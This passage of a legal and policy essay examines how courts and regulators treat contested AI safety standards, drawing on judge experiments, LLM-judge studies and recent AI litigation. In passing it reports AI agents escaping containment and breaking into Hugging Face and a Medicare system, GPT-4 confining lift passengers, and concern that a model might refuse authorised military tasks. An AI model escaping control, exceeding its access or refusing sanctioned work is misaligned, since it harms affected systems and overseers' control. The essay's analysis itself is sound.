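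Experiments avoid this problem because many judges can decide the same case, but the rate of disagreement still doesn't show why they disagree. Suppose two judges decide cases with two possible outcomes and disagree in 20% of them. In each of those cases, either the law allowed both outcomes or one judge was wrong. If the law always had a single answer, the judges' error rates must average at least 10%. If neither judge erred, the law left at least 20% of the cases open. If the law left 10% open, the judges' error rates must average at least 5%. Fischman plots these combinations as a curve. A follower of Dworkin and a follower of Koskenniemi can choose different points on it, but neither can say that error and indeterminacy are both rare.

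*Empirical Doctrine* argues that no imaginable empirical method could measure how determinate legal doctrine is. This seems right if determinacy means that the law itself requires one answer, because the researcher would already have to know that answer. The argument is much weaker against measuring whether competent people agree.

### A war crimes appeal in the laboratory

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. (Later papers report 31 or 29 judges.) The judges read briefs from both sides, the agreed facts, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one precedent. They had to decide whether the defendant had aided and abetted war crimes. The statute punishes aiding and abetting but does not define it. The same form of liability divided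 American appeals courts in the suits against Talisman and Cisco.

Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied whether the precedent favoured the defence or the prosecution, and whether the defendant was a regretful, conciliatory Croat or a hateful Serb nationalist. The defendant's character had no bearing on whether he had committed the crime. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character.

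About 30 judges is a small sample, and a larger version of the experiment found a smaller effect. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reports on 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The gap between the two defendants shrank to nine percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.06). The precedents had an even smaller effect. The strongest one for the defence was a disguised version of the tribunal's real ruling on the same facts, yet judges who read it upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges who read the precedent for the prosecution. This estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with no effect but also with odds of upholding the conviction four times as high under the prosecution's precedent.

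Legal culture mattered, in that judges' use of the documents and the kinds of reasons they gave varied by country. The textbook division between common law countries, where precedents formally bind, and civil law countries explained none of this variation. The American and Indian judges, both from common law countries, were among the least alike. Chinese judges, whose system has no formal doctrine of binding precedent, did respond to precedent when the researchers analysed them separately.

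The experiment cannot yield a kappa, because every judge decided versions of one case. It measures what influences judges' decisions more than how often they agree. The case was also hard. The real defendant was Momčilo Perišić, a former head of the Yugoslav army's general staff. One panel of the tribunal's appeals chamber acquitted him in 2013 and another later rejected its reasoning at length, so even a specialised court applying its own statute did not reach a single answer.

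Judges in laboratory experiments also have no colleagues to persuade and no higher court to reverse them. Spamann and colleagues point out that every American court has followed the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, including those that had previously decided the other way. They conclude that precedent can clearly settle outcomes where everyone understands what it stands for and a higher court enforces it. Frontier AI has few such precedents, and no court has authority over all states to enforce them.

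### GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the bench

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the American version of the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. Law students had responded the same way in the experiment. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like a judge, such as by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the study that Anthropic's Claude drafted and the two researchers edited, GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

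Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), gave GPT-5 a different experiment, which Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). The judges decided a lawsuit over a car accident that happened in one state, while both parties lived in another. Wyoming courts had to follow a rule and apply the law of the place of the accident, while South Dakota courts had to follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which on these facts was normally the parties' home state. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time under both the rule and the standard, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. The judges did somewhat better under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

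The judges were right about as often as chance would predict with two possible outcomes, but that doesn't show how often they agreed with one another. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (2023), a shorter account by Spamann and Klerman, reports that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide as if the older rule applied. If every judge had done that in both courts, they would have agreed completely and been right in about half the cases. The experiment also found no bias towards the more sympathetic party, so the claim that sympathy sways judges but not models depends heavily on the small American sample in the war crimes study.

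GPT-5's result shows that a model can apply a settled rule, and even a fairly open standard, without mistakes. But the researchers could mark the answers only because American lawyers broadly agree on how to choose the governing law in such an accident. States have not agreed on whether an agent that reads files on a foreign government's server violates sovereignty, so answers to that question can't be marked in the same way. Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5 (2025). These may well make fewer mistakes, but they wouldn't resolve the disagreement between states.

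### One reader, many times

If a model gives the same verdict in a hundred runs, its answer is stable, but the runs still count as one reader's opinion. Even that stability can depend on the question. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and diverged from human judgments, and that changing a question's format could change the answer.

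Adding other models helps less than one might hope, because developers train them on much of the same text. If a popular textbook misstates a treaty, several models may repeat the mistake. Kappa does not correct for this. It removes the agreement that two readers would reach by accident, but not the agreement that comes from a common source. (Judges who went to the same few law schools raise a milder version of the problem.)

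The text that models share also gives a partial picture of how judges decide. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said that models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judicial opinions. In the war crimes experiment, the American judges wrote about precedent, although the defendant's character apparently influenced their decisions more. A model trained on such opinions could learn that precedent decides cases. Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal needs a model to predict what a court will do, and this model might do that poorly even if it agreed with other models about the law.

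Judges or models can also agree on a wrong answer. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly in the same way. If a third judge who is always right joins them, the court becomes less consistent but more accurate. Making AI models agree on a norm could therefore make their verdicts worse, if it removed the one model that applied the norm correctly.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) also objects that advocates of interpretation by language models have no plausible account yet of what makes a text, whether a human or a computer wrote it, a legitimate act of legal interpretation. A court deciding a dispute between states has that authority partly because the states accepted its jurisdiction. States could presumably give a panel of models the same role by treaty. Without such a treaty, even unanimous agreement among models is at most evidence of how people commonly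 read the text.

### When models apply written principles

AI companies already give their models general norms to interpret. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Some echo the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as one about "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Five openly available models judged whether a chatbot's responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each principle.

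On 20 of the 56 principles, at least one of the five models dissented in more than half of the conversations. On two principles, the models split in over 85% of conversations. One requires a response to recognise a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination, and the other requires it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Counting a single dissent as a split is a strict test, since six of the ten possible pairs of models still agree when the split is four to one. But even if every split were four to one, two models picked at random would agree in at most 66% of conversations on these two principles (the 15% without a split, plus six-tenths of the other 85%).

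The method may have created some of this disagreement. Anthropic's principles ask a model to choose the better of two responses, and He and colleagues turned them into duties that a single response must meet. It is often easier to say which of two answers shows more respect for equality than to say whether advice on a spreadsheet "clearly" recognises a right to equality. The five models were also fairly small, so some may simply have misread a conversation. But they came from only three developers and probably shared much of their training data. Such similar models should, if anything, agree too easily, so disagreement among them is stronger evidence that a norm is vague than agreement would have been that it is clear.

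The researchers who developed Constitutional AI conceded, in a passage Caputo quotes, that a principle such as "good for humanity" leaves its interpretation to the AI system, where it presumably depends on the training data in some complex way. In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-4 was told that it controlled a lift and had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. After a passenger said the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, the model locked a couple in the lift for their own safety. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them any longer might do more harm than good.

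He and colleagues then told the five models how to interpret the five most disputed principles. They tried 12 strategies adapted from law, including a narrow reading that keeps to the words and a broad one that follows the purpose. Without instruction, disagreement was at or near its highest on all five principles. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a principle about not making unsupported assumptions about users, but only a few did so for the principle about humanity's benefit. Rewriting ambiguous principles also made the verdicts more consistent.

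These results give some support to the idea behind treaty-following agents, that an agreed method of interpretation makes verdicts more uniform. But the narrow and broad readings produced opposite verdicts in some conversations, so whoever chooses the method also decides those cases. When they weren't told which reading to use, all five models tended towards the broad one, so a government that wanted its treaty read narrowly would have to specify that.

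### Testing models on human rights and the law of war

The pilot study *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, May 2026) tested four models directly on international law, using scenarios about the right to water. In one, the standpipes in an informal settlement are often dry while the state spends its budget on industrial projects. The models had to identify the kind of violation, name the applicable rule, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and propose remedies. Overall, Google's Gemini 3 scored 58%, OpenAI's GPT-5 54%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 51% and a small open model, Qwen 3.5-9B, 34%.

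These scores measure how often a model matched the answer key, not how often the models agreed with one another. Low scores could mean that the models reason badly about human rights, or that the questions have no single answer. Human rights experts also rated the questions, and their ratings suggest that both are partly true:

| Task | Expert ratings that passed the questions | Best model's score |
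|---|---|---|
| Name the applicable rule | 91% | 77% |
| Propose remedies | 85% | 63% |
| Identify the kind of violation | 73% | 54% and 71% (two versions) |
| Rank rules by authority and relevance | 63% | 24% |

The models did best on the questions that experts liked most, and worst on those they liked least. Some experts objected that a scenario could involve several kinds of failure, so Thais and colleagues changed the question to ask which was most present. This change makes the answers easier to mark, but a lawyer who named another failure would not necessarily be wrong.

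In the pilot, two human annotators each rated the same 40 answers from 1 to 5 to calibrate the automatic marking of proposed remedies. When Thais and colleagues converted the ratings to pass or fail, with 4 as the pass mark, the annotators agreed about as often as chance would predict (kappa = 0.02). The raw ratings were somewhat correlated (rank correlation = 0.42), so the annotators may have had similar views about which answers were better but different ideas of what was good enough. Many disputes about "adequate" or "reasonable" measures have this form. However, two annotators' ratings of 40 answers are weak evidence about human rights lawyers in general.

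The pilot has other limits. It covers one right, and three of its scenarios received no expert ratings because annotators dropped out. It was also in English, and Thais and colleagues cite 2026 work by Samway and others in which models' performance on human rights questions varied with the input language. If a model applies a norm differently when the question is translated, states that use different languages cannot rely on it for a common verdict.

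AI models have been tested even less on humanitarian law. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits*, an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, that the tests frontier developers use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell cover neither international law nor military decision support. Yet the US military used language models to identify and prioritise targets in its 2026 war with Iran, in which it struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Thais and colleagues mention one proposed benchmark on the protections of the Geneva Conventions, so researchers have begun to address this gap.

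Shoker and Dorsey doubt that a written test would be enough, because a model that answers exam questions well may still contribute to unlawful attacks if its users have no time to check its output. Some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to approve a target that an AI system had suggested. Shoker and Dorsey would therefore test the whole system, including the operators, the command structure and the pace of work, and have states show before deployment that it can comply with the law.

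This is a sensible demand, but such a test also needs agreed answers to mark against. Lawyers from any country would agree that a system fails if it recommends shooting soldiers who are surrendering. For other questions, such as how many civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on a general, the evaluators would first have to ask military lawyers from several countries to judge the same cases separately, and see how far their answers differ. If they differ widely, a model's score would depend mainly on which country's lawyers supplied the answers.

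## How courts should treat contested AI safety standards

A judge has to decide a lawsuit even when experts disagree, whereas an evaluator can drop a test question if lawyers disagree too much about the answer. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and damages a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for skipping a containment check. One qualified expert testifies that any careful developer would have run the check, and another testifies that it would have wasted money. The check is then a contested safety standard, meaning a proposed measure whose content or adequacy qualified experts dispute.

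National law would almost certainly govern the case, since international law places no direct duty on the developer and the *Cisco* decision left little room to sue over international norms in American courts. The usual claim would be negligence, which would require the hospital to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the damage. "Reasonable care" is vague in much the same way as the due diligence that states owe one another, so an international court could learn from how national judges have applied the reasonable care standard.

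The judge could follow industry practice, follow what a regulator has accepted, weigh the science herself, or ask only whether the developer reached its decision in a reasoned way.

### What other developers do

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed weather warnings that would probably have sent them to shelter. Although few tug owners supplied radios at the time, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but thought that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a new device, and that courts must ultimately decide what is required. Custom is therefore evidence of due care, but not conclusive evidence.

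The best argument for following custom is that developers understand their systems far better than judges do, and a judge who departs from their practice may demand something useless. English medical law goes furthest in deferring to custom. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, even if other doctors disagree. The House of Lords added in 1997 that the supporting opinion must withstand logical analysis. Applied to AI, this rule would let developers win almost every dispute over a contested standard, because some responsible expert would usually support what they did.

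Deferring to industry custom in frontier AI, as courts often do in medicine, seems too generous to developers. Medical custom has developed over decades and mainly affects patients whom doctors are trying to help. In frontier AI, a handful of competing companies set the custom, much of it is only months old, and the people at risk are often strangers. Every company might skip a check because none wants to be slower than the others. A court could reasonably treat custom as strong evidence against a developer that does less than its competitors, but as weak evidence in favour of one that does the same.

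Hand also made a finer point that suits AI rather well. He thought there was no settled custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not, and he was content to say that the owners who had them were right. OpenAI has blocked live internet access in some research environments since the Medicare breach. If another developer has not, a court could ask it to explain why. (American evidence rules stop a plaintiff from using a company's own later repairs to prove its earlier negligence, but they generally allow evidence of what other companies do.)

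### The Hand formula

Hand stated a more general test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York harbour and sank. An owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

P should be the risk that the precaution would remove, which may be less than the whole risk. Suppose a containment check costs $200,000 and a breach would cost $50 million. Skipping the check is negligent if it would remove a risk of more than 0.4% ($200,000 / $50 million). An expert who puts that risk at 0.1% values the check at $50,000 and would call skipping it sensible. An expert who puts it at 2% values the check at $1 million and would call skipping it negligent. They reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about the risk, even though they agree on the law,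 the cost of the check and the size of the loss.

Their disagreement matters only because the threshold lies between their estimates. If the check had cost more or less, it might not have:

| Cost of the check | Threshold | Verdict at a risk of 0.1% | Verdict at a risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 0.08% | Negligent | Negligent |
| $200,000 | 0.4% | Not negligent | Negligent |
| $1.5 million | 3% | Not negligent | Not negligent |

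A judge should therefore work out the threshold before hearing days of testimony about the risk. Experts' estimates can differ by a factor of twenty without affecting the verdict, including when the possible loss is very large. If a breach would cost $50 billion, the threshold for the $200,000 check falls to 0.0004%, and both experts would condemn skipping it.

When the threshold lies between the estimates, the verdict can depend on how the judge handles her uncertainty about which expert is right. Suppose she gives the expert who estimated a 2% risk a 30% chance of being right and the other expert a 70% chance. If she adopts the more credible estimate, the developer wins. If she averages them by those weights, the risk is 0.67%, the check was worth $335,000, and the developer loses. Averaging favours the hospital here once she gives the more alarmed expert about a 16% chance of being right.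 Averaging seems better for judging precautions, since a careful company would also have allowed for the chance that the higher estimate was correct. But civil courts usually ask which side's account is more likely than not to be true, which pushes judges and juries towards picking one expert.

The formula also needs a figure for L, which is hard to give for a lost life and impossible for human extinction. Juries mostly don't use the formula, because judges usually tell them to decide what a reasonable person would have done. It is therefore more useful for identifying what the parties disagree about than for predicting a verdict.

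### Which experts may testify

In American federal courts, an expert must satisfy the judge before testifying. The leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), concerned a morning-sickness drug that two families blamed for their children's birth defects. Until then, many courts had asked only whether the expert's method was generally accepted. The Supreme Court told judges to ask whether it was reliable, and suggested several things to consider:

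- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate, and any standards for using it
- whether the relevant field accepts it.

The Court later extended this task to testimony from engineers and other experts who rely on experience. Since December 2023, the federal rule has expressly required the party calling an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable.

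Suppose the hospital's expert ran the agent 500 times in a simulated network without the check. It escaped ten times, and the check would have stopped every escape. Others can repeat the method behind her 2% estimate, and its margin of error, roughly 1% to 4%, is entirely above the threshold. The developer could object that a simulation differs from the real network, but judges often leave such objections to cross-examination. If she had instead reached 2% by reflection alone, the judge might exclude her testimony. The hospital would then probably lose, because it has the burden of proof.

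The best argument for weighing the science is that the verdict then depends on how dangerous the conduct was, not on what competitors or officials thought. *Daubert* helps by excluding experts who offer only their reputations. But experts can still honestly disagree, because the one who says 0.1% may have equally good data from a slightly different version of the model. Two juries could hear both experts and reach different conclusions about the same check, which leaves developers without a determinate standard. The test also works worst for the gravest risks, because they have the least data. The developer usually holds most of the data, so a plaintiff's expert may be unable to test anything until the court orders the company to provide access.

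### When a regulator has already decided

A regulator can examine many developers' data and tell all of them in advance what it expects. If it has accepted a developer's precautions, a court that second-guesses that decision makes the rules less predictable. But the regulator may have set only a minimum, relied on what the developer told it, or acted before the danger was known.

American drug and device cases suggest a sensible compromise in which courts follow a regulator more closely the more thoroughly it examined the precise risk. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her forearm after a clinic injected a nausea drug by a risky method. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's label, which warned of the risk but did not forbid the method, yet the Supreme Court let her keep her damages. A year earlier, the Court had held that the agency's much more thorough approval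 of certain medical devices blocks most claims of this kind. Those cases turned on whether federal law displaced state law, but their results fit this approach. No American regulator yet approves frontier models the way the agency approves those devices, so for now a court would have little to follow.

### Was the decision reasoned?

Courts that review government agencies often ask the more modest question of whether the agency reasoned adequately. In 1983 the US Supreme Court considered the Reagan administration's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The administration had concluded that automatic belts would do little good because drivers could detach them. The justices set the decision aside, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. They did not decide how many lives the rule would save.

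The International Court of Justice did something similar in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). A 1946 treaty lets a state permit the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Australia argued that Japan's programme in the Southern Ocean did not qualify. The two sides' scientists disagreed about the value of the research. The Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to Japan's own stated objectives, and said its role was not to resolve questions of scientific or whaling policy. Because the test was objective, Japan could not meet it by sincerity alone.

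Japan lost by twelve votes to four, mainly for reasons that a non-scientist can follow. It had roughly doubled its yearly target for minke whales without a clear explanation, and its own expert conceded that its explanations of sample sizes had not always been clear. It produced no evidence that it had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. It planned to take 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, but took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in seven seasons, and did not revise the plan. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and the research on them had produced two peer-reviewed papers.

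A court could treat the hospital's claim the same way. It would ask whether the developer had estimated the risk of escape, what data it had used, whether it had considered a cheaper partial check, and whether it had revisited the estimate after the July 2026 incidents. The developer would win if it had done all this and arrived at 0.1%, but if it had never estimated the risk, it would lose without the court having to choose between the experts. Competent judges should agree on these questions more often than on the risk itself, so this approach probably offers the most determinate standard available while the science is unsettled.

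This approach has drawbacks, though. The hospital gets nothing if the developer was careful but wrong. A company can also produce an impressive file to justify a decision it has already made. Judge Hisashi Owada, who dissented in the whaling case, thought that the Court had done much of the scientific assessment it claimed to avoid. Judging a state by its "stated objectives" is also useful only if something stops it from choosing easy ones. The treaty's words "scientific research" limited what Japan could choose, but a developer might aim merely to contain its agents "where practicable". And a state that loses because of its reasoning can try again with better reasons. In 2015 Japan began a new research programme in the same waters, with a smaller target of 333 minke whales.

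### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

Two American courts recently reviewed a dispute over a safety standard for frontier AI, consisting of two limits on military use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. In late 2025 the Pentagon, also officially called the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

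On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Anthropic sued in California. It also sued in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., because the department had relied on a second statute as well.

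In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, though the company lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and exceeded a statute aimed at adversaries who "sabotage" or "subvert" military systems. She also found the designation arbitrary and capricious, applying the test from the 1983 airbag case. The department's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, dated one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Nothing in the record discussed less intrusive measures, which the statute required Hegseth to consider. The official who assessed the risk was also negotiating the contract, and the day after the designation he emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

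The Washington court reached the opposite result under the other statute. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that it refused in April to suspend the designation during an active military conflict, and denied Anthropic's petitions on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that two of the three judges found "ample support" for the department's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The two judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held its motives irrelevant. The statute covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate,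 or control". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

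Neither court judged Anthropic's safety limits on their merits. Lin treated the company's defence of them as speech on a matter of public concern, which the Constitution protects whether or not the speaker is right. She did make findings about the technology, such as that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, but the government had offered no contrary evidence. She also noted that the department remained free to choose another supplier. The Washington majority asked whether the department's fear was reasonable, without considering whether Claude was fit to run a weapon.

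This restraint seems right, because nobody needed a ruling on Claude's reliability to decide whether the government had followed the law. But the case also shows a weakness of deference, which is that uncertainty about AI tends to help whichever side the court defers to. Anthropic cited its model's unreliability as a reason for its limits. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with the department's distrust of the vendor, could justify the designation. The department was also a dissatisfied customer, which is a reason to give its view of the product's safety less weight than an independent regulator's.

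### Strict liability

Courts can avoid much of the argument about reasonable care by making developers pay for the damage regardless of how careful they were. American courts apply this rule, called strict liability, to defective products and to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting.

Under strict liability, the developer in the containment case would owe $50 million after any breach it caused. If it trusts the 0.1% estimate, it expects to save $150,000 on average by skipping the check, but if the true figure is 2%, skipping the check loses it $800,000 on average. The judge does not need to know which estimate is right. The company has a financial reason to find out, and it knows more about its agent than anyone else.

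The incentive fails if the company cannot pay. A developer with only $5 million to lose would skip the $200,000 check unless the check removed a risk of more than 4%, so it would skip the check even on the more alarming estimate. Large developers have far more money, but the worst harms could still exceed what they have. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), the complaint in a November lawsuit against five developers cites a filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, so that companies pay something for risking catastrophes that would bankrupt them.

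The experts' disagreement can also matter when a court decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous and therefore subject to strict liability. Under an influential American summary of the law, the activity must be uncommon and must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training a frontier model is uncommon, but experts disagree about how much risk remains despite reasonable care.

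Product liability has a similar problem, because the plaintiff normally has to show a defect. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, accuses the company of defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. In California, a design can be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, which is close to the Hand formula. The main difference is that once the plaintiff shows the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits were greater, so it loses if the experts are evenly matched.

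The European Union has gone somewhat further. Its new product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. A court may presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would help an injured patient but not the hospital.

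### A lawsuit to halt frontier development

Strict liability compensates people after they have been harmed, so it is little use against a harm that nobody survives. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the Superior Court in San Francisco to prevent such a harm. They asked for an order forbidding each company to develop or deploy any system more capable than its most capable current model.

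The plaintiffs rely on state law rather than international law. According to Athrappully, they invoke section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition, and argue that the companies violate three of the state's public policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, keeping businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access. California courts have used several tests of an "unfair" practice. Under one, they weigh the harm to victims against the usefulness of the practice. Under another, they consider whether the practice offends a policy set out in a particular law. The complaint seems designed for a test of the second kind, which would let the plaintiffs argue that the legislature has already set the norm and the judge only has to apply it.

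The policy on computer access is the most definite of the three, and agents have clearly broken into other people's systems. But it more easily supports an order to contain agents than an order to stop building better ones. "Safe development" would support the broader order, but the judge would have to decide what makes development safe, which is what the experts disagree about.

The plaintiffs try to avoid a contest between experts by quoting the defendants. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the complaint accuses the companies of knowing that no reliable method of control exists, and mentions Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. Such statements are good evidence of what executives believed, but much weaker evidence of P, the probability of loss in the Hand formula. A disastrous outcome is not a defined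 loss, and the relevant figure is the risk that halting these five companies would remove, which might be much smaller if other developers carried on.

The plaintiffs must also show that the companies have injured them. They say they had to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, and California's highest court accepted that kind of injury under the same statute in 2023.

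The order itself would be fairly clear about a model that was better at everything, but less clear about one that was better at chemistry and worse at writing software. Two other requests to courts show why some standards are easier to enforce than others. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked its judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, and asked courts to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A judge could easily establish whether OpenAI has an outside overseer. To decide whether a model is aligned with human values, she would have to choose between experts who disagree about how to test for alignment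 and perhaps about which values count. Florida's request is therefore much easier to enforce, although somebody would still have to decide what the overseer should require.

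## How regulators should treat contested AI safety standards

A regulator can act before anyone is harmed, but it usually has less evidence than a court would have afterwards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. For the containment check that the hospital's experts disagreed about, a regulator could let each developer decide and hold it to its decision, write a general duty and let a code fill in the details, send in outside auditors, or ask the industry to agree on a minimum. Governments are now trying all four approaches.

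### Holding developers to their own plans

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten matters that the framework must address, including how the developer recognises a model that could cause a catastrophe and how it reduces the risk. The statute does not specify the precautions, so a developer must run the containment check only if its framework promises to. Breaking such a promise can cost up to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

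This spares officials from choosing between experts, and it gives them a determinate standard wherever the developer has written a precise one. The first dispute under the law showed how much depends on the drafting. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving or sabotaging its developer. OpenAI answered that they were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for that kind of autonomy. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents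 and found no ambiguity. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, some experts again questioned the company's safeguards against misalignment (Fortune, 2026).

The law also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break. Its good-faith defence covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so a developer that made a precise promise in good faith and then broke it would still be liable.

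The developer is responsible for updating the framework when the science changes. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, so it can drop a check before explaining why. California's Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether definitions such as "frontier model" need updating, but it can only make recommendations. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust which developers were covered and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped both provisions to address opponents' concerns.

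The parts that the legislature did specify are fairly definite but leave gaps. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted as one, since nobody was hurt, the damage was small and the agent is not known to have deceived OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the attorney general has subpoenaed the company over Hugging Face and other incidents.

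### The EU's duties and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets out the main duties in the legislation itself. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall into this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

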